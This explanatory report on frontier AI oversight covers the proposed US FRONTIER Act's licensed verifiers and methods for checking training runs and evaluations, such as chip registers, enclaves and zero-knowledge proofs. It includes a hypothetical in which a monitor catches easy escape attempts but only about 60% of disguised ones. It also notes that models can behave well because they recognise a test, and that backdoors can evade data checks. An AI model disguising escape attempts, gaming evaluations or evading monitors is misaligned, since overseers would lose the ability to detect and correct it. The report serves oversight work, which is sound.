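A developer would count as "large" if it had revenue of more than $50 million over the past three years and had spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own framework, a compulsory version of the compliance review. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The company could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though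 the company could require the auditor to read the records on company premises and could restrict note-taking.

A developer counts as "very large" if it has had revenue of more than $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. Such a developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government to check AI companies' safety measures. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally.

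### How a verifier gets a licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and other methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would recommend and check repairs, and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Verifiers would have to report their funding sources.

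Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if it seriously departed from its plan, stopped being independent or used methods that new technology had made obsolete. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find.

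Companies would choose their own verifiers. The bill leaves most rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary and does not say how companies should pay for verification. It bans payments that depend on the result of the annual compliance audit, but its section on verifiers has no such ban. It does not require companies to change verifiers periodically, nor does it stop them from replacing one they find too strict. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became much more honest under a package of changes that included random assignment and central payment, which suggests that the Under Secretary's rules would need to cover how verifiers are chosen and paid.

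The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings or to see whether a company had made the repairs it promised. This power resembles Gujarat's repeat measurements.

### What counts as safe enough

Verifiers would judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

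Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will help someone cause an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is 0.001 × 100,000 × $10 million, or $1 billion. The benefits are 200 times larger, so the model passes a simple comparison of the two, although many people would want the company to reduce the danger further. The people who benefit may also not be the people who would die.

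The larger practical problem is that nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 1,000 for an event that has never happened. Two competent verifiers' estimates could differ by a factor of 100. A fixed limit would avoid weighing lives against revenue, but verifiers would still have to estimate the probability. The bill leaves them to propose the methods. This could encourage better methods, but it would also let a lenient verifier choose favourable assumptions if the Under Secretary approved its plan.

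### What happens after a bad finding

A verifier would have to send a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not negotiate over the wording before the government saw it. The company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan was good enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy. If officials thought the company had removed too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to decide whether the redactions were justified.

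If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to send a further report within a week. METR has no such duty in its reviews of Anthropic, although it can choose to update them.

A company that refuses a verifier access or fails to respond to its report could have to pay up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not directly require the company to make the repairs the verifier recommends. The Under Secretary could write rules on when repairs are compulsory. Without such rules, a company could describe an inadequate plan, publish the verifier's criticism of it and keep using the model.

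The Secretary of Commerce would have a stronger power only in an emergency. A verifier that concluded a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals based on new findings. Breaking an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke it deliberately could go to prison for up to 10 years. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

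This would be a much stronger sanction than any state AI law provides, and it would apply before a model's release. But the gap between the two powers is a problem. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Someone may steal the model before the danger is obvious enough to satisfy a hearing officer.

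### Immunity for verifiers

The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. Only people who were seriously injured, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of deliberate misconduct. If a model destroyed $2 billion of property without injuring anyone, the property's owners could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied in its report.

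Without some protection from lawsuits, few organisations would take on the work, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. But the threat of a lawsuit also makes auditors careful. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says the aim is a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under this bill they would be accountable mainly through their licences, so a verifier that expected to leave the business soon would have little to lose.

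### Anthropic's draft and the bills' prospects

Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill of its own, which leaked. Mowshowitz described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing no law, because it would override so much state law. Calvin made a similar objection and criticised the "enormously high bar" that the draft appeared to set for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

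That criticism is awkward for Amodei, who had argued publicly in June that the government should be able to block releases. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. The FRONTIER Act has a related weakness, because its emergency orders would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

Neither text is law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space and Technology on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill's first six sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could become part of a larger package ready for a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

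The July version of the bill was meant to override the laws in California, New York and Illinois, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) acknowledges. It would have replaced Illinois's requirement for outside audits with a federal one. By late November, however, Trahan was rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive.

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 must start again. Trahan's party will then control both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This improves her chances of passing a version that protects state laws, though Trump would not necessarily sign it. Anthropic's draft cannot become law unless a member of Congress introduces it.

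Even after a quick vote, the Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies would not need a verifier until a year after the first suitable one was licensed.

### Levels of assurance

"Audit" can mean a week of testing or a year inside the company. In their January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit's result.

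| Level | Access and method | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, with some non-public information | Limited, because the auditor takes much of the company's evidence on trust; similar to the best current practice |
| 2 | Broader access to internal evidence and to how the company makes decisions | Greater, because the auditor can check more of the company's statements |
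| 3 | Deeper access and more demanding checks on the evidence itself | High enough to address the possibility that the company is misleading the auditor |
| 4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | High enough, in principle, for countries that distrust each other to rely on it in a treaty |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The two higher levels need better methods and technology. METR's first review of Anthropic was probably close to the first level, since METR had to rely on the company's good faith for many answers. METR's staff inside Anthropic now have access that could support a review closer to the second level.

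The proposed audits would be broader than the FRONTIER Act, which deals with catastrophes. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would examine the company as a whole as well as individual models.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose financial ties and would set waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing. They also propose standard contract terms and an "auditor of auditors." The FRONTIER Act assigns part of that oversight role to the Under Secretary, while the accord doesn't assign it to anyone.

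### One claim and three checks

Suppose a company announces that it can safely use a new model internally because a monitoring system watches its AI agents. The company promised in its framework that the system would watch every agent and catch at least 95% of planted escape attempts. In the company's test, the system caught 196 of 200, or 98%.

The announcement doesn't mention that the monitoring system covers only 80% of the company's agents, because one research team never connected its agents. It also doesn't mention that all 200 planted attempts were easy to recognise. When an agent disguises what it is doing, the system catches only 60% of attempts.

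| | Auditor under the accord | Compliance reviewer | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the monitoring system work as the company intends? | Has the company kept the promises in its framework? | Are the company's safeguards good enough? |
| Likely method | Repeat the company's test | Compare a list of all agents with the monitoring records | Do both, and try disguised attempts |
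| Finds the unconnected agents? | Only if the company includes coverage in the audit | Yes, if the list is complete | Yes, if the list is complete |
| Finds the weakness against disguise? | Probably not | Probably not, because the framework does not say how hard the test must be | Yes, if its approved methods include a harder test |
| Who learns of the problem? | The board committee | The company, and the public if the company agreed to publish | The company and the government, then the public in redacted form |

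The verifier could calculate that if disguised attempts were spread evenly among all the agents, the system would catch 0.8 × 0.6, or 48% of them, far less than 98%. But the company could still use the model while it argued about repairs, unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk or the Under Secretary's rules required repairs.

The accord's auditor might do just as well if the company hired a skilled one and gave it a broad assignment, but a licensed verifier would have a legal right to the records and a duty to report any important limits on its access. All three would depend on the company's list of agents, and a dishonest company could leave the research team off it. Checking the list against electricity or computing records might reveal the omission.

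### Competing to be lenient

If companies choose their verifiers, a verifier can win business by asking fewer questions. American research ethics boards have faced the same temptation. Very large AI developers would be even more valuable clients, and a verifier might have only one or two of them.

Fathom sees competition as an advantage, because licensed verifiers could improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite a law. The government could also revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved poor in practice. Revocation would work well for common failures, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could look successful for years. If its clients together had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of ten years passing without one would be about 90% (0.99¹⁰).

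The Under Secretary would therefore need to identify lenient verifiers without waiting for disasters. Frequent repeat assessments by a different verifier would be a better test. The bill permits these but sets no minimum number. Its other safeguard is an annual report by the Government Accountability Office on whether verifiers are independent and whether there are enough of them.

### False reassurance

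An audit can make the public less safe if people trust it more than it deserves. Customers may not notice that an auditor checked only whether a company's controls worked as designed. The accord makes such misplaced trust more likely, because a company could truthfully announce that it had hired an independent auditor by 31 December without saying what the auditor would examine.

Assurance levels would help if companies had to state them beside any public claim about an audit. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that verifiers report limits on what they could see would also help. But neither would prevent a mistaken verdict based on the wrong test, and a government licence could make people more likely to believe that verdict.

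Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made as the work happens and truly independent verification. The bill would require companies and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years, but it does not itself list the records a company must create during training or testing. If engineers discussed a warning sign in a call and nobody wrote it down, a verifier who arrived four months later might never learn of it. Regulations could require companies to create such records, which would cost little compared with training a model.

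### Leaks and scarce experts

A verifier could hold the security plans and unreleased test results of several competing companies, which would make it an even more attractive target for hackers than METR. The FRONTIER Act would let companies impose reasonable, narrowly tailored security rules, such as keeping the most sensitive records on their own machines. A company could misuse these rules to slow an investigation, so the requirement that verifiers describe any serious limits on their access matters here too.

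Finding enough qualified people may be harder. Six companies are supposed to hire auditors by the end of December, and several of the best-known evaluators already work inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The amuseonx newsletter, otherwise sympathetic to a national law, warns that a shortage of approved assessors could keep new companies out of the market. The shortage is less of a concern for licensed verifiers, since only developers with billions of dollars in revenue would need one, but smaller firms could still struggle to find people for the annual compliance audits.

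The bill would let verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole. But its timetable could leave companies waiting for a verifier, because the duty to hire one begins a year after the first verifier with room for a client is licensed, even if several companies need one by then. Strict independence rules would also exclude some of the people who know frontier models best, since many of them have worked for the companies that make them. A waiting period would exclude fewer of them than a permanent ban, but some auditors would still be loyal to their former employers.

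## Checking a training run or a test without seeing the model

Researchers have designed ways for outsiders to confirm a company's claims about a training run or a test without access to the model's weights, so that the outsiders cannot leak them. The approaches discussed at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on verifying AI development, included secure hardware, cryptographic proofs, repeating parts of a computation, and physical sensors.

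Most of these methods use a hash, a short code calculated from a file with a standard formula. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash. A company that hands over a hash of its weights has committed itself to those weights without revealing them.

### Snapshots, records and a register of chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for detecting large training runs that break a rule, such as a limit on computing power or a ban on certain training data. It has five steps:

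1. Governments track specialised AI chips from the factory onwards and keep a register of who owns each one.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The company keeps the copy, and the chip stores a hash of it that the company cannot alter.
3. The company keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and the weights it saved along the way. It gives inspectors only hashes of this record.
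4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. The company loads the matching snapshot and training record onto computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. These computers repeat parts of the run to check that the record would have produced the snapshot, then check the run against the rule.

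The snapshots have to come at random times because a company that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. Inspectors learn whether the checks passed but don't see the data or the weights.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction f of a company's chips took part in an undeclared run. A randomly chosen chip has a 1 − f chance of not being one of them, so inspectors who check n chips have a (1 − f)^n chance of finding none and a 1 − (1 − f)^n chance of finding at least one. If f is 1% and inspectors check 300 chips, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

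A large company can hide a run more easily than a small one because the same run uses a smaller fraction of its chips. A run on 1,000 chips uses 1% of a stock of 100,000 but only 0.1% of a stock of a million. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run, inspectors would need to check about 300 randomly chosen chips in the first case and about 3,000 in the second.

A chip is useful evidence only if it took a snapshot during the run. Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot every ten days. Over 30 days, about 95% of the chips would take at least one, which reduces the useful fraction from 1% to 0.95% and the chance of detection from 95% to 94%.

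Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to make about 60 inspections a year at a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the threshold in California's law. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 400 times smaller, would take 24,300 inspections a year, so the scheme is practical only for very large runs. Monitoring ten million chips more powerful than the H100 worldwide for runs of 10^25 operations would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

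### Hidden chips and forged records

The formula covers only chips on the register. If the company moved half of the undeclared run to unregistered chips, f would fall to about 0.5% and the chance of detection to 78%. If it moved the whole run, no number of inspections would find it. Shavit thought a register was feasible because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make such advanced chips in 2023. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features.

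Electricity use could help reveal a hidden data centre. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a study of how often such readings would raise false alarms.

A company could also show inspectors a forged record of a permitted run. If inspectors recognised such forgeries 60% of the time, their overall chance of catching the company would fall from 95% to 57% (0.95 × 0.6). Checking more chips would barely help if the same forgery explained every snapshot. Shavit left open how to detect forged records reliably.

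The chips are another weak point because an owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat their protections. Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the damage from tampering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead describes a way to fingerprint the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, so the two sides don't need to trust the same processor. The fingerprints are raw evidence of how a company used its chips, and someone still has to check them against the company's account.

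Even a technically sound system would need companies and governments to accept it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys chip tracking, inspections and similar methods, but it assesses only whether they are technically feasible and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method meant to make records harder to forge. Before training starts, the company commits to its data by hashing every item in the training set, combining the hashes with a random number and hashing the result to get a "seed". The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it will train on the data. If the company later declares a slightly different set of data, the seed changes, and the new order doesn't match the weights saved during training.

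The verifier then tests whether each saved version of the model was trained on the data declared for that stage. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so the verifier can look for this effect in a 1% sample of the data. These tests need about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. If something looks wrong, the verifier repeats that stage from the previous saved version and compares the results, which takes additional computing. The two sets of weights should be close but won't match exactly, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on real hardware.

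Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of false record, mainly with a version of GPT-2 that has 124 million parameters (another word for weights).

| False record | Result |
|---|---|
| The company joins parts of two separate runs | Caught: the weights jump suddenly, and the model shows no memory of the earlier data |
| It invents intermediate versions to smooth over the jump | Caught: the invented versions show no memory of the data declared for them |
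| It trains on extra, undeclared data | The memory test missed it; repeating the suspicious stage caught it |
| It leaves out some of the declared data | The memory test flagged it even when only 5% was missing; repeating the stage could confirm it |

The verifier could not run a memory test on undeclared data because it did not know what to look for. In the experiment, adding 5% computer code to the data for one stage of training caused an unusually large change in the weights, so the verifier knew which stage to check. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stages. It would also miss small changes to the weights, which could be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

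The method does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training, so the company cannot commit to that data in advance. The verifier also has to see the data and weights, unless both sides use a trusted set of computers like Shavit's.

### Secure hardware that signs the result

Other methods check whether a particular model got a claimed score on a particular set of test questions. Some chips can run software in an enclave, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software with a secret key installed at the factory. Outsiders can check the signature to confirm which software is running, a process called attestation.

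In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used an enclave to test a company's model without revealing the model to the auditor or the test to the company. Both sides check the enclave's software, then send in the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and produces a signed statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. A customer could later ask for a similar statement with each answer, to confirm that the answer came from the tested model.

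The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. It used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an AI chip without an enclave. The compressed model answered 51% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 59% for the uncompressed one. An audit of a compressed model can therefore mislead auditors about the original.

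AI chips with built-in enclaves have since removed most of the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that the protection slowed a well-configured model with 229 billion parameters by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight. Training on eight chips slowed by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also reports small slowdowns on secure AI chips. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, not whether the protection would withstand an attack.

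*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported a test of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on questions that Google could not see. The questions came from the AI testing consortium MLCommons and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. Keeping the questions secret stops a company from training its next model on them, deliberately or by accident.

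Google had unusual control over the arrangement. Enclaves are supposed to be safe unless the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider conspire, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, and some of Google's code was closed to inspection because replacing it would have taken too much work. AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted it. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, disclose these weaknesses and plan to address them.

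Running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that it would also create more places from which the model or the questions could leak. Using an enclave also leaves open who may publish the result. The two sides choose beforehand who will receive it, so a company could agree to a secret test on the condition that the score stays secret too.

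### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs, so the verifier does not have to trust a chip manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI tests. The company publishes a hash of its weights and proves that a model whose weights match that hash gave each answer. A customer who later suspects that the company has switched models can demand a proof for a particular reply.

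South and colleagues could do this only for small models, including a small copy of GPT-2. Newer systems handle much larger ones.

| System | Model | Measured speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes |

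The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the others come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). They aren't directly comparable because the systems used different hardware and lengths of text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model alone and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. A test with 1,000 answers of that length would take about 26 hours on one chip and cost $64, which any AI company could afford. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model.

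Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary system takes to process the same text. Zero-knowledge proofs of training, which are also in development (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026), could remove the need to show a verifier the training data.

A more basic problem is that these systems prove how a modified version of the model behaves. Companies normally run models with approximate decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly between machines. Sable and FlashProve replace this with exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original only 86% of the time, although its versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests. Unless customers also use the modified version,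 a proof about its safety may not apply to the model they use.

Song proposes checking random samples of the original model's calculations instead. The company can then run its model normally, but under the default settings it could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Stricter settings would need more samples and cost more.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can confirm which calculation ran, but not that the test was good. In the invented example of the company with a monitoring system, a signed result would confirm that the system caught 196 of 200 planted escape attempts, but it would not show that all 200 were easy to recognise. A proof could also be valid when a model behaves well because it recognises the test.

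Companies can choose which results to prove. Trask and colleagues cite research that found one leading AI company had tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. The company could have provided a valid proof for each score. Requiring companies to register each test before running it would make missing results easier to notice.

Models that a company uses only internally are harder to check, because there are no customers to demand proof of where a reply came from. Shavit suggests that chips could take snapshots of models in use as well as in training. An inspector could then check whether staff were using the model that had passed the test.

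Long tests of AI agents are also difficult to check. Sable has produced proofs for texts of up to 16,384 tokens, while many of the transcripts from OpenAI's Hugging Face incident contained millions. A proof of the model's calculations would also not cover the websites and programs that an agent used. Secure hardware could protect a record of the whole session more cheaply, but someone would still have to interpret it. A signed log would not have stopped OpenAI's staff from misjudging the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face.
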